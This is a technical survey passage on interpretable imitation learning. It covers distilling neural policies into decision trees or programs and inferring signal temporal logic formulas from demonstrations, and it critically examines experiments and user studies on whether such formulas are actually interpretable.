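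INTERPRETER, a method Kohler and colleagues presented in 2024, makes replacement easier by turning the tree into a Python program that people can edit. The manual for the submarine game Seaquest tells players to rescue divers, but the game's reward doesn't include rescues, and the networks did not learn to bring divers to the surface. The researchers added one line to a 32-node program so that the submarine goes up whenever a diver's horizontal position is above zero. The submarine then saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent. This shows how useful a readable controller can be, though the new line describes what the researchers wanted rather than anything the network had learned.

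Their edit to a Pong program is closer to an explanation. One of the program's six tests used the vertical position of the opponent's paddle, which is 99.9 per cent correlated with the ball's. The researchers found this case of causal confusion by reading the program, and corrected it without retraining by replacing the paddle's position with the ball's. The edited program played equally well in the normal game, and its performance no longer dropped in a version where the opponent stands still after returning the ball.

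The program's use of the opponent's paddle doesn't establish that the network relied on it too. When two positions almost always match, the tree-fitting algorithm may select either one, regardless of which one the network uses. Distillation is a form of imitation, so a copy can develop its own causal confusion. Running the copy and collecting labels from the network doesn't solve this problem if the game keeps the two positions together. An engineer can solve it by giving the network altered screens in which the opponent's paddle is somewhere else.

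### Studies with people

Silva and colleagues gave 15 people three cart-pole controllers: a decision tree, a decision list (a series of if-then rules to check in order) and a small network. For each controller, participants worked out which action it would choose in each of five states, then rated how interpretable and usable it was. They rated the tree and the list significantly higher than the network and took significantly less time to work through them.

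Working out a controller's action is the right kind of task for measuring simulatability, but the published results include only ratings and times, not the number of correct answers. They show that people found the tree and list quicker and more pleasant to use than the network, but not whether they predicted the actions more accurately. The researchers had also simplified the network's weights to make the arithmetic easier, which favored the network in the comparison. Participants who saw the full network afterwards said they would have given up on it.

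The team in this study trained the tree and list directly by reinforcement learning rather than copying them from a network. They used a smooth version in which each test combines several inputs and changes gradually from one outcome to the other, then rounded it to ordinary tests on single inputs. Rounding lowered the tree's average reward from 500 to 499.5 on cart-pole and from 97.9 to −88 in LunarLander. A readable tree can therefore differ greatly from the model that training produced, even if that model was already a kind of tree.

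To evaluate INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues asked 19 machine learning practitioners to compare four Pong policies, each produced by a different method. Participants rated each policy from 0 to 10 on how well they could see what influences the action, how well they could follow the decision, how much they trusted the policy, and how easily they could correct it. INTERPRETER's program scored highest on the measures reported. However, the researchers told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and did not ask them to predict any actions. One of the rival policies was also a set of very long polynomial equations. The scores may therefore mostly reflect how approachable each policy looked at first sight.

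Another experiment in the paper shows that even a perfect copy can be awkward to read. The researchers used INTERPRETER to copy an expert's rule for fertilising maize, which gives amounts of 27, 35 and 54 at 39, 45 and 80 days after sowing. The resulting program gave the same amount as the rule every time. But its first test is whether the nitrogen value minus the number of days since planting is below −17.5, and this difference has no obvious meaning. An agricultural expert confirmed that the program used sensible inputs, but the original rule is much easier to understand.

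INTERPRETER lets a tree test the difference between any two inputs as well as single inputs. This greatly improved performance in the Atari games, where trees limited to single inputs scored far below the networks. Kohler and colleagues argue that the differences remain easy to understand because they represent, for example, distances along an axis. That is true of the vertical gap between a paddle and the ball. But because the method allows any pair of inputs, the Seaquest program also subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position, which does not give a distance along any axis.

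### Measuring readability without people

In the 2025 study, Kohler and colleagues compared linear policies, two kinds of tree and small networks by running time and program size. They used running time as a proxy for the effort of tracing one decision, and program size as a proxy for the effort of reading the whole policy.

These measurements would be misleading if each policy ran in its usual software, which hides most of the operations, so two networks of very different sizes can take almost the same time. The researchers therefore "unfolded" every policy into plain Python, writing out each multiplication and comparison in sequence. For example, a linear policy for the MountainCar task becomes three weighted sums followed by comparisons to find the largest.

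Trees did better than networks on the time measure, because the program follows only one path through a tree. On the size measure, networks sometimes did better than trees with a similar number of parameters. No type of policy was best across all tasks. In LunarLander, a small network gave the best combination of reward and readability on both measures, while in Pong a tree did. In Seaquest, which has 180 inputs, none of the copies reached the 2,000 points that the researchers required for a solution.

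These results count against the assumption that a tree is always the most readable choice, but they depend on how well the measurements represent human effort. Kohler and colleagues note that their time measurements agree with the earlier user studies of trees and equations. That supports the general ranking, but no one in this study had to understand the particular policies. The measurements also ignore what the inputs mean, so renaming "distance to the pedestrian" as "F7" would hardly change either number.

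### Inputs, size and missing features

All these copies need inputs that someone has already turned into meaningful quantities. VIPER's Pong tree received the movement of the ball and paddle, the racing program received sensor readings, and INTERPRETER's Atari programs received object positions taken from the game's memory. A copy can't use information that its inputs leave out. Kohler and colleagues give an example from Seaquest, where a program can't respond to low oxygen by surfacing if its inputs don't include the oxygen level. In Ms. Pac-Man, software that extracts the objects may treat the maze walls as background and leave them out.

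Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2020), in *Modelling Agent Policies with Interpretable Imitation Learning*, measured the effect of such choices in a traffic simulator. They copied two hand-written controllers into decision trees, so they knew what the trees should find. One controller was itself a tree with 39 leaves and six input features. The other considered more of the nearby vehicles and included a formula that adjusts continuously. They generated 308 candidate features, such as the distance to the next junction, and let the tree-fitting algorithm choose among them.

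Even the smallest trees tested chose the right action more than 90 per cent of the time on average. Accuracy never rose above about 97.5 per cent for the controller with the continuous formula, because no finite tree can reproduce that formula exactly. If the errors were independent, a tree with that accuracy would match the controller at every step in 8 per cent of 100-step runs.

The team also tried a plausible set of features that described the positions and movements of nearby vehicles but not the junctions. Accuracy fell, and the resulting trees caused frequent collisions or standstills when they controlled the traffic. Trees trained only on the smallest road layout also did badly on the others, probably because that layout produced too little variety in how vehicles were arranged. For the two controllers, some medium-sized trees failed less often than the largest trees, which had not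 been simplified. Bewley and colleagues suggest that smaller trees may change the acceleration less often and so drive more smoothly.

Trees also tend to grow with the difficulty of the task. VIPER needed 3 nodes for cart-pole, 31 for the simplified Pong and 769 for the Atari version. For half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, it needed 9,757 and still scored slightly less than the network (4,014 against 4,189). With programs limited to 64 nodes, INTERPRETER matched its network on half-cheetah but failed to control two other simulated robots, Walker2d and Hopper. Part of the problem is that an ordinary tree gives one fixed action per leaf, so it needs many leaves to approximate a smoothly changing steering angle. Bastani and colleagues avoided this in one cart-pole experiment by putting a linear formula in each leaf, and three nodes were enough.

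Camera-based policies make both problems harder. A tree could test the brightness of individual pixels, but a reader would learn nothing from those thresholds. If another network first detects pedestrians and measures their distance, the tree can use those distances, but it can't show why the detector missed someone. Features that a network extracts may also lack names, as in Qian and colleagues' trees for Ms. Pac-Man. For a VLA policy that plans 50 actions at once, each leaf would have to contain the whole sequence, which is 350 numbers for an arm with seven joints.

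An engineer could instead build a tree on the named internal features of a VLA policy. One test might check whether the "bowl grasped" feature is active. However, under Ahmed and colleagues' naming rule, a feature can have that name even if it is inactive most of the time the robot is holding the bowl. The tree would then take the wrong branch whenever the robot was holding the bowl but the feature was inactive.

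## Learning temporal logic formulas from demonstrations

A decision tree chooses an action from the inputs at one moment, so it describes tasks that extend over time awkwardly. Temporal logic can exactly express requirements on a whole trajectory, such as "go to region A or region B, then to region C." Its formulas mostly describe the task, because they separate the trajectories that achieve it from those that don't, without specifying how a controller should produce them. Researchers infer formulas from demonstrations for much the same reason they infer rewards, in the hope that people will find a formula easier to read.

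### Signal temporal logic

Linear temporal logic (LTL) is the usual language for specifying how software should behave over time. It applies to statements that are true or false at each step, such as "the robot is in the kitchen". Signal temporal logic (STL) applies to measured quantities that change continuously and can include deadlines.

Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026), in *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control*, build STL formulas from threshold predicates, which have the form $\mu(x)\ge 0$ for some function $\mu$ of the state $x$. For example, "the distance $d$ to region C is at most 0.69" becomes $0.69-d\ge 0$. An engineer can join predicates with "and" ($\wedge$), "or" ($\vee$) and "not" ($\neg$), and apply two temporal operators to the result:

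- $\mathbf{F}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, read "eventually", requires $\varphi$ to hold at one or more moments between $a$ and $b$ time units from now.
- $\mathbf{G}_{[a,b]}\,\varphi$, read "always", requires $\varphi$ to hold at every moment in that window.

Both are special cases of a third operator, "until", which requires one condition to hold up to the moment another becomes true. The operators can also apply to each other, and their order matters. $\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,(v<1)$ requires the car to slow down at some point and then stay slow. $\mathbf{G}\,\mathbf{F}\,(v<1)$ requires it to slow down again and again, but lets it speed up in between.

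### The satisfaction margin

The satisfaction margin measures how strongly a trajectory satisfies or violates a formula. It is positive when the trajectory satisfies the formula and negative when the trajectory violates it. Most of the STL literature calls this margin robustness, but it is unrelated to adversarial training.

For a threshold predicate, the margin is $\mu(x)$ at that moment. "Not" reverses the sign. "And" takes the smaller of two margins, because both parts must hold, and "or" takes the larger. For the same reason, "always" takes the minimum over its window and "eventually" takes the maximum.

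Suppose a robot's distances to the centre of region C over five steps are 3.0, 2.0, 1.1, 0.6 and 0.9, and the threshold is 0.69:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance $d$ | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| $0.69-d$ | −2.31 | −1.31 | −0.41 | 0.09 | −0.21 |

The robot satisfies "eventually below 0.69" by a margin of 0.09, the largest number in the bottom row. "Always below 0.69" has a margin of −2.31, the smallest number, because the robot starts far outside the region.

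In this example, each margin depends on a single step. The margin of the "eventually" formula would still be 0.09 whatever route the robot took in the other four steps, as long as it came no closer than 0.6. In formulas that mix quantities, the margin also compares numbers in different units, such as distance in metres and speed in metres per second.

A car can get a large margin without behaving well. The earlier formula requires a car's speed $v$ to fall below 1 metre per second within 3 seconds whenever its distance $d$ from a pedestrian is less than 10 metres. "If A then B" means "not A, or B", so at each moment the margin is the larger of $d-10$ and the best value of $1-v$ over the next 3 seconds. A car that stops properly 5 metres from the pedestrian gets a margin of at most 1, while a car parked 100 metres away gets 90. Training a policy to maximise this margin would therefore reward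 parking far from the pedestrian more than stopping properly nearby.

### How a program infers a formula

The usual starting point is a set of trajectories labelled right or wrong. The program looks for a formula that the right ones satisfy and the wrong ones break, and measures its errors by the misclassification rate:

$$\text{MCR} = \frac{\text{wrong trajectories accepted} + \text{right trajectories rejected}}{\text{all trajectories}}$$

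In the simplest method, an engineer supplies a formula template and the program fits only the numbers in it. Suppose the template is "eventually $d<c$", where $d$ is the robot's distance to region C. Two right runs come as close as 0.5 and 0.6, and two wrong runs get no closer than 0.9 and 1.2. Any $c$ between 0.6 and 0.9 separates the right runs from the wrong ones, and 0.75 leaves the widest margin. But if the robot also has to visit region A first, this template can't express that requirement for any value of $c$.

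Other methods also infer the structure, meaning which operators the formula contains and in what order. One method uses a decision tree in which each node can test a short temporal formula instead of a single input. The program joins the conditions along each path with "and", and joins the paths that end in "right" with "or". Enumeration tries structures one at a time, starting with the shortest. *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (Neider and Roy, 2025) surveys such methods for LTL, including ones that use a general-purpose logic solver for the search. The solver looks for a formula of size one that fits every example, then size two, and so on, so the first formula it finds is the shortest that fits.

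Neider and Roy point out that, without a limit on the formula's size, a program can always fit the examples by listing the differences between each right example and each wrong one. Such a formula is long and contains no general pattern, so it is useless as an explanation.

Neural networks can turn the choice of structure into ordinary training. Fronda and Abbas (2022), in *Differentiable Inference of Temporal Logic Formulas*, use a version of STL that refers to the past, where "once" takes the place of "eventually". One unit of their network computes the margin of "once $\varphi$" by keeping a running maximum:

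$$r_t = \max(\varphi_t,\; r_{t-1})$$

Here $\varphi_t$ is the margin of $\varphi$ at step $t$. Other units compute "and", "or" and "always". Choice blocks between these units receive several candidate margins and pass on only one. Training adjusts a weight for each candidate, and rounding sets all but one weight to zero, so a person can read the formula from the finished network. A network with ten two-way choices covers up to 1,024 structures. On four datasets, this method made about as many errors as, or fewer than, enumeration and a method that searches a restricted class of formulas.

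*Learning Signal Temporal Logic through Neural Network for Interpretable Classification* (2022) describes a similar network for part of STL. The network takes a trajectory and outputs the margin of the learned formula, whose sign gives the predicted label. *Multi-class Temporal Logic Neural Networks* (2024) extends this approach to several types of behaviour and reports that the extended method was much more efficient than a decision-tree method. An ordinary recurrent network was also efficient but did not produce a description of each type.

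Many different formulas may fit the same examples. If every good run ends with the car stopped two metres before the crosswalk and every bad run crosses it at speed, then "eventually stop" and "never come within a metre of the crosswalk" fit equally well. Fronda and Abbas found that different formulas often had similar misclassification rates on the same data, and they argue that this weakens the case for treating any of them as an explanation. Inferred rewards are ambiguous in a similar way.

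### Why the program needs examples of wrong behaviour

Demonstrations normally show only correct behaviour, which isn't enough to select a formula. Without the two wrong runs in the template example, every threshold above 0.6 would fit, including one of several kilometres. Neider and Roy note that the shortest formula consistent with only correct examples is "true", which every trajectory satisfies.

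They describe a remedy: searching for the strictest formula of a given size. The program keeps generating wrong examples of its own until no stricter formula of that size accepts all the demonstrations. This avoids the formula "true", but the result may be too strict. In the example, the strictest threshold would be just above 0.6, which would reject a good new run that came within 0.62.

Engineers can also record or simulate failures, but Liu and colleagues argue that engineers will never collect enough of them. It is easy to simulate a car running a red light, but the car could also stop much too far back or keep speeding up and slowing down, and nobody can list every such mistake in advance. Liu and colleagues' method, interpretable generative adversarial imitation learning, gets its examples of wrong behavior from the policy during training.

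### A formula in place of the discriminator

The method trains a policy network against an inference network, which serves as the discriminator and uses an STL formula to do so. The policy network is recurrent, meaning it keeps a memory of earlier states, because the right action can depend on the past. For example, a robot that has to shuttle between two regions can't tell from its position alone, when it is halfway between them, which one it visited last.

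Let $r_i$ be the inference network's estimate of the margin for trajectory $i$. The estimate is a smooth approximation with the same sign as the true margin. Let the label $l_i$ be 1 for an expert trajectory and −1 for a wrong one. The inference network minimises

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max(0,\;\epsilon-l_i r_i) \;+\; \beta_1\,\mathrm{Reg} \;-\; \beta_2\,\epsilon$$

The first term penalises every trajectory that isn't on the correct side by at least $\epsilon$. With $\epsilon=0.2$, an expert trajectory with a margin of 0.09 adds 0.11 to the sum, and a wrong one with a margin of −0.31 adds nothing. $\mathrm{Reg}$ penalises complicated formulas. The last term rewards a wide gap between the two groups. For a fixed formula, widening the gap lowers the loss as long as the share of trajectories that fall short of it is below $\beta_2$. The constants $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, which the researchers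 choose, therefore influence how detailed the formula is.

The policy network maximises the average margin of its own runs:

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M} r\big(\bar{x}^{\,j}_{\text{agent}},\,\bar{x}^{\,j}_{\text{env}}\big)$$

The program draws starting states for the agent and takes the movements of everything around it, $\bar{x}_{\text{env}}$, from the recordings. It then computes the agent's movements from its equations of motion, which must be known and differentiable. Because every step is differentiable, the program can compute how each weight of the policy affects the margin, whereas GAIL has to estimate such effects by trial and error in the environment. The drawback is that the surroundings only replay their recorded movements, so another driver can't react to the agent.

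Training repeats these steps:

1. The inference network learns a formula that separates the expert's trajectories from the wrong ones. If there are no wrong ones yet, a policy with random weights produces some.
2. The policy network learns to satisfy that formula as strongly as possible.
3. The program runs the new policy, labels all its trajectories as wrong and adds them to the data.

The loop stops when the inference network can no longer reach a misclassification rate of zero. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that the network can't distinguish the policy's runs from the expert's. It could also mean that the search missed a formula that would have told them apart. They report that ordinary gradient training tended to get stuck, so they combined it with a slower global search.

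Unlike GAIL's discriminator, the inference network still has to reject the runs of earlier policies, so its formula doesn't become uninformative as soon as the learner matches the expert. But the program labels every run the policy produces as wrong, even if nothing was wrong with it. The formula may therefore include harmless differences between the expert and an early version of the policy.

### The robot and the missing obstacle

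Liu and colleagues tested the method on two simulated tasks. In one, a robot starts in a corner of a flat area, goes to region A or region B, then goes to region C, and always avoids an obstacle. They collected 300 expert trajectories of 20 steps each and no wrong ones. Before training, they converted the robot's positions into distances to the centres of the three regions and the obstacle. After four iterations the inference network had produced this formula:

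$$\big(\mathbf{F}_{[2,14]}\,(d_A<1.5)\;\vee\;\mathbf{F}_{[4,12]}\,(d_B<0.86)\big)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[12,20]}\,(d_C<0.69)$$

The formula requires the robot to come either within 1.5 of A between steps 2 and 14 or within 0.86 of B between steps 4 and 12, and then to come within 0.69 of C between steps 12 and 20. Liu and colleagues conclude that the formula reveals the task, and the final policy satisfies it.

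Yet the formula doesn't include the obstacle, even though the expert avoided it in every demonstration and the program had the distance to it as an input. A robot that drove straight through the obstacle could satisfy the formula. Liu and colleagues explain that the other three distances were enough to classify the data and that their method favours simple formulas. The formula would have needed the obstacle only if some wrong run had visited the right regions at the right times and also hit it. The preference for short formulas stops a program from memorising its examples, but it also removes any rule that the available failures don't break.

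An engineer could add a rule about the obstacle by hand, but only if she already knew the obstacle mattered. Someone with only the formula would have no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

The formula doesn't fully enforce the order of the visits either. The windows for A and C overlap between steps 12 and 14, so a robot fast enough to reach C at step 12 and A at step 14 would satisfy it.

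Unlike the expert, the learned policy also tended to go to B from every starting position, because varying its choice would not have increased the margin. No STL formula could detect this difference, because an STL formula is evaluated on one trajectory at a time, and each of these trajectories is acceptable. To require a mixture of destinations, a formula would have to refer to the policy's probabilities, for example "visit A in at least 30 per cent of runs". *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a method that infers such formulas and uses them to distinguish desirable from undesirable strategies learned by reinforcement learning.

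### The car behind the obscured crosswalk

In the other task, which is similar to the crosswalk example, the policy controls a car, called the ego car, that approaches an unmarked crosswalk in fog. Another car, driven sensibly, is ahead of it in the next lane and blocks its view. The other car brakes if a pedestrian is crossing, so the ego car has to infer the pedestrian's presence from the other car's speed. The researchers generated 800 trajectories in the driving simulator CARLA, 200 for each combination of right or wrong driving with or without a pedestrian. In the right trajectories, the ego car stops if the other car stops and otherwise keeps going, while in the wrong ones it does the reverse.

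After three iterations the formula was as follows, with $v_o$ for the other car's speed and $v_e$ for the ego car's:

$$\begin{aligned}&\big(\mathbf{G}_{[45,47]}(v_o>2.35)\wedge\mathbf{G}_{[20,57]}(v_e>1.31)\wedge\mathbf{G}_{[24,46]}(v_e<5.55)\big)\\ \vee\;&\big(\mathbf{F}_{[42,55]}(v_o<2.94)\wedge\mathbf{F}_{[20,57]}(v_e<0.01)\wedge\mathbf{G}_{[24,46]}(v_e<5.55)\big)\end{aligned}$$

Liu and colleagues translate this into two if-then rules. If the other car stays above 2.35 between steps 45 and 47, the ego car must keep moving. If the other car drops below 2.94 at some point between steps 42 and 55, the ego car must come to a full stop. In both cases, the ego car must stay below 5.55 between steps 24 and 46.

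The formula itself contains "or" rather than "if". The translation works only if exactly one of the two conditions on the other car is true, which the researchers say is the case for every trajectory in their data. At least one is always true, because a car that slows to 2.35 or less between steps 45 and 47 has also dropped below 2.94. But both can be true at once, and then the ego car can choose:

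| Other car's behaviour | Above 2.35 in steps 45–47 | Below 2.94 at some point in steps 42–55 | What the formula lets the ego car do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant speed of 4 | Yes | No | Keep moving |
| Stationary from step 44 | No | Yes | Stop |
| Constant speed of 2.5 | Yes | Yes | Either |
| Speed of 4 until step 48, stationary from step 52 | Yes | Yes | Either |

The last row shows the dangerous case, in which the other car brakes for a pedestrian who steps out slightly late and the formula still allows the ego car to drive on.

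In some of these cases, driving on even gives a larger margin than stopping. With the other car at a constant 2.5, an ego car that keeps a steady speed of 3 has a margin of 0.15, which is how far the other car is above 2.35. If the ego car stops instead and can't reverse, its margin is at most 0.01, because its speed can't fall further than that below the threshold of 0.01. Training a policy to maximise the margin would therefore encourage it to keep driving.

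The formula also omits the positions of both cars. The ego car can satisfy the stopping rule by halting briefly at step 20, far from the crosswalk, and then driving across it. Because the time windows are measured from the start of the recording, the rules would apply at the wrong moments if the cars began further back.

The formulas for the car and the robot therefore both fail validation. They separate the recorded trajectories correctly, so they accurately summarize the differences in the data, but they don't define the task.

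This experiment shows the benefit of using the policy's own runs as wrong examples. After the first iteration, the ego car drove so fast that it stopped far past the other car when a pedestrian was present. None of the original 400 wrong trajectories showed anything like this. Later iterations kept the ego car's speed below 5.55 during the approach, and its trajectories moved closer to the expert's. The value 5.55 only separated the expert from earlier policies, though it could easily be mistaken for a speed limit.

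All this evidence comes from two simulations with simple, known equations for the agent's movement. In CARLA, where cars behave more realistically, the simulator's own controller had to steer the car along the path the policy planned. The 2024 paper doesn't compare the method with cloning or GAIL, and nobody asked users to read the formulas. The later version, *Interpretable Imitation Learning via Generative Adversarial STL Inference and Control* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), also relies on simulations.

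### Editing the formula and retraining

A learned formula can be extended with rules that the demonstrations don't contain. Liu and colleagues added a rule by hand that kept the ego car's speed above −1 and at or below 10 throughout the run. They then lowered the limit from 10 to 4 for imagined roadworks and retrained the policy. Its new trajectories obeyed both the lower limit and the learned rules. Cloning alone could not have achieved this, because both cars exceeded 4 in the recordings, which contain no example of driving that slowly in this situation.

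However, the researchers had written the limit themselves, so they already knew what it meant and where to find it. The experiment shows that retraining can make a policy follow an added rule, but not that a person could find and correct a mistake in the learned part, which would be a better test of interpretability. The added limit and the learned condition can also interact. If an engineer raised the limit to 12 for a faster road, the learned condition would still keep the car below 5.55 for nearly half the run, and she might not realise why.

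Retraining is necessary because the formula doesn't control the car. Aloor, Patrikar and colleagues (2022), in *Follow The Rules*, avoid retraining by using formulas while the system runs. They trained an adversarial imitation policy on 111 days of recorded flights around a small airport without a control tower. Before each manoeuvre, a search program simulates possible sequences of actions. It favours actions that the policy considers likely, and also those with a high satisfaction margin for a hand-written formula. The landing formula requires the aircraft to pass through the stages of the standard approach in order:

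$$\mathbf{F}\big(\Phi_1\wedge\mathbf{F}(\Phi_2\wedge\mathbf{F}\,\mathbf{G}\,\Phi_3)\big)$$

$\Phi_1$, $\Phi_2$ and $\Phi_3$ mean that the aircraft is in the region for each successive stage. The paper reports a 60 per cent improvement in performance over imitation methods that don't use the formulas. An engineer can change the rule without changing the network, though the search favours following the rule but doesn't guarantee it. Writing the formula by hand also makes sense here because the recorded pilots followed the pattern in different ways, so a formula inferred from their flights might have described their habits rather than the rule.

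### Learning the constraint when the goal is known

Cho, Jang and Park (2025) assume that the reward is known and infer only the constraint that the expert obeyed while pursuing it. Their method, inverse logic-constraint learning (*ILCL*), uses truncated linear temporal logic, which has thresholds and the operator "until" but no explicit time windows.

A genetic algorithm searches for the formula. It starts from a population of short formulas, then repeatedly swaps parts between them, replaces or removes parts, and inserts new operators. For each structure, a separate search fits the thresholds. The score of a formula $\varphi$ is

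$$\text{score}(\varphi)=\frac{\text{policy runs that break }\varphi}{\text{all policy runs}}\times\begin{cases}1 & \text{if every demonstration satisfies }\varphi\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

minus a penalty for length. A formula that rejects 80 of 100 policy runs and accepts all the demonstrations scores 0.8 before the penalty. If it rejects a single demonstration, it scores nothing, so one careless demonstration can rule out the correct formula. Reinforcement learning then trains a policy to earn as much reward as possible while satisfying the best formula, and the runs of this policy become new wrong examples.

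These wrong examples are probably more informative than those in Liu and colleagues' method. A policy rewarded for reaching its goal quickly will take any short cut the current formula allows. If the short cut leads through an obstacle, the search can use that example to add a rule against it.

Cho and colleagues tested this on four simulated tasks whose constraints they had written themselves, so they could compare the learned formulas with the true ones. The table shows how often runs that fully satisfied a learned formula still broke the true one. These violations are therefore due to errors in the learned formula, not to a policy that failed to follow it.

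| Task | True constraint | Runs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Navigation | Always avoid red regions, and avoid blue ones until reaching green | 1.3% |
| Navigation | Visit red, then green, then blue | 18.5% |
| Wiping a surface | Press firmly between two points and avoid contact elsewhere | 0% |
| Inserting a peg | Keep the peg touching the hole once it is tilted, and touching the gripper until it is in | 11.2% |

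In the first navigation task, the true thresholds for red, blue and green were 0.2, 0.25 and 0.08, and the learned ones were 0.205, 0.267 and 0.081. The formula for the second looks quite different from the true one. With $r$, $g$ and $b$ for being at a red, green or blue region, and ignoring small differences in the thresholds, the two are

$$\text{true: }\;\mathbf{F}\big(r\wedge\mathbf{F}(g\wedge\mathbf{F}\,b)\big)\qquad\text{learned: }\;\big((\mathbf{F}\,b)\;\mathbf{U}\;g\big)\;\mathbf{U}\;r$$

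where $\mathbf{U}$ stands for "until". In most runs the learned version also leads the robot to red, green and blue in that order. But it places a requirement only on the steps before the robot reaches red, so a robot that starts at red satisfies it immediately and never has to visit the others.

When Cho and colleagues trained policies with the learned constraints in new environments, their method, ILCL, broke the true constraint less often than the five methods they compared it with. The other methods broke it in more than 85.9 per cent of runs, except for one that often got stuck at the start of the wiping task. In the hardest transfer, from nearly upright holes to holes tilted by 45 or 90 degrees, ILCL's policies still broke the constraint in 63.3 per cent of runs. The researchers say that most of these violations were slight and that their training method partly trades the constraint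 for reward.

They also tested the peg constraint on a real robot arm, which inserted the peg into holes tilted by 90, 60 and −25 degrees. For each hole, the policy trained on the arm for four hours. They present this as a demonstration and give no success rate.

This evidence is stronger than the evidence for Liu and colleagues' formulas, because Cho and colleagues compared the learned formulas with known constraints and applied them in new settings. But they gave the method information it might not have in practice, namely the reward and the quantities that appear in the true constraint, such as the distance to the nearest red region. They also say that the contest between formula and policy often ends with a poor formula, so they keep the formulas from all the rounds and select the one whose policy acts most like the expert.

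### The cost of the search

The number of candidate formulas grows quickly. Cho and colleagues build their starting formulas from every state variable, each with an upper or a lower threshold, and one temporal operator. With $k$ variables, this gives

$$6k+8k^2$$

formulas. The navigation tasks have 10 variables and therefore 860 starting formulas. The peg task has 22 variables and 4,004. To reduce this number, the researchers use only some of the variables. None of these formulas combines two temporal operators, as all four true constraints do, and each one still needs its thresholds fitted to the data.

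Theoretical results suggest that better programming won't remove this difficulty entirely. *Learning temporal formulas from examples is hard* (Mascle, Fijalkow and Lagarde, 2023) studies LTL formulas built from "eventually", "always", "next", "and" and "or". For most combinations of these operators, finding a formula that fits the examples is NP-complete. This means that a computer can check a proposed formula quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that such a method exists. The problem is this hard even when the only operators are "eventually" and "and", both of which the robot formula uses. *The Complexity of Learning Temporal Properties* (Bordais, Neider and Roy, 2024) proves that the problem is also NP-complete for LTL and two related logics when the formula can contain any number of operators that join two parts, such as "and"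 or "until".

These theorems concern the worst case, and a particular set of demonstrations may be much easier to learn from. They also concern LTL, where each statement is true or false. A program that infers STL has to choose thresholds and time windows as well.

Researchers give up guarantees to gain speed. According to Neider and Roy's survey, most solver-based methods for LTL always find a formula if one exists and return the shortest, but they become slow on large problems. Some enumeration methods run on graphics processors and handle much more data, but don't guarantee the shortest formula. The neural methods in the survey can learn from large, noisy datasets but guarantee nothing about the result. Fronda and Abbas found that enumeration worked well for short formulas, but its running time could rise dramatically as the formulas got longer. Liu and colleagues say their global search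 requires a lot of computation for large networks, and Cho and colleagues stop theirs after four or five steps per round. If a rule is missing from a learned formula, the expert may not have followed it, the data may not have required it, or the search may have ended before reaching a formula that included it.

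## Whether people understand temporal logic formulas

The robot's learned formula leaves out the obstacle, and the car's formula allows it to keep driving when a pedestrian steps out late. A careful enough reader can find both faults. Researchers who call such formulas interpretable assume that people will find such faults in practice, but only a few studies have tested this.

### The case for formulas

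Every symbol in a temporal logic formula has a fixed meaning, unlike the weights of a deep network. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026) also contrasts formal specifications with natural language, which is ambiguous. For example, *Enhancing Transformation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic Using LLMs* (2025) gives a safety requirement for an automatic gearbox: for the next 27 time units, whenever the speed is above 50, the engine's revolutions per minute should be below 3,000 "in three time units". That could mean exactly three units later or at some moment within three units. An engineer who writes the requirement in STL has to choose between

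$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,27]}(\text{speed}>50\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[3,3]}\,\text{rpm}<3000)\quad\text{and}\quad\mathbf{G}_{[0,27]}(\text{speed}>50\rightarrow\mathbf{F}_{[0,3]}\,\text{rpm}<3000)$$

Temporal logic formulas are often short, and anyone who knows the notation can put one into words, because each operator corresponds to a phrase such as "always" or "at some point". *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) calls STL intuitive.

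These are real advantages, but they belong to the notation. Because the meaning is fixed, a computer can work out whether a given run satisfies the formula. It doesn't follow that a person can foresee all the runs that the formula allows. Siu and colleagues quote this example from work on learning formulas from data:

$$(\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_2)\vee(\neg\varphi_1\wedge\varphi_3),\quad \varphi_1=\mathbf{G}_{[470,491]}(z<1.69),\;\; \varphi_2=\mathbf{G}_{[473,490]}(v_y\ge 3.31),\;\; \varphi_3=\mathbf{F}_{[473,491]}(y<10.54)$$

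In words, if $z$ stays below 1.69 from time 470 to 491, then $v_y$ must be at least 3.31 from 473 to 490. Otherwise $y$ must fall below 10.54 at some point between 473 and 491. Even with this accurate translation, most readers couldn't say what the system is supposed to do.

Siu and colleagues also checked how researchers had supported the claim that formulas are interpretable. They searched Web of Science for papers from 2012 to 2022 that mention temporal logic together with interpretability, explainability or transparency. Of the 38 results, 25 claimed that people can interpret formal specifications. None of the 25 had tested this on anyone except its authors. Three cited supporting social science research, but none used it in its method.

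The search covered a single database and ended in 2022. However, *STL: Still Tricky Logic* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024) points to six papers that claim to learn interpretable policies but give no evidence that people can interpret them. One of them is Liu and colleagues' 2024 paper on the robot and the car.

### Judging formulas in a game

In Siu and colleagues' experiment, 62 adults judged specifications for a game of capture the flag on a grid. Most were volunteers from the general public, and the researchers also invited people from formal methods research groups. The blue team wins if it brings a flag home without being caught by red agents, which never move. After an introduction to STL and some practice questions with feedback, each participant saw 30 specifications, each with a map of the game, and chose one of three answers for each: valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy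 it, or invalid because some plans satisfy it and lose. They earned money for every correct answer.

On average, participants answered 45 per cent of the questions correctly, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. Random guessing among the three answers would give 33 per cent, but answering "valid" every time would give about 50 per cent, because half of the specifications were valid. The second comparison is slightly unfair, since participants didn't know this proportion.

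Unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main cause of the errors. Participants saw some specifications as formulas, some as indented English text and some as decision trees. Their accuracy did not differ significantly between the three formats, although they tended to prefer the English. The length and nesting of the formulas had no significant effect on accuracy either. There was a slight trend towards more errors on complicated specifications, but even the longest had only 49 symbols.

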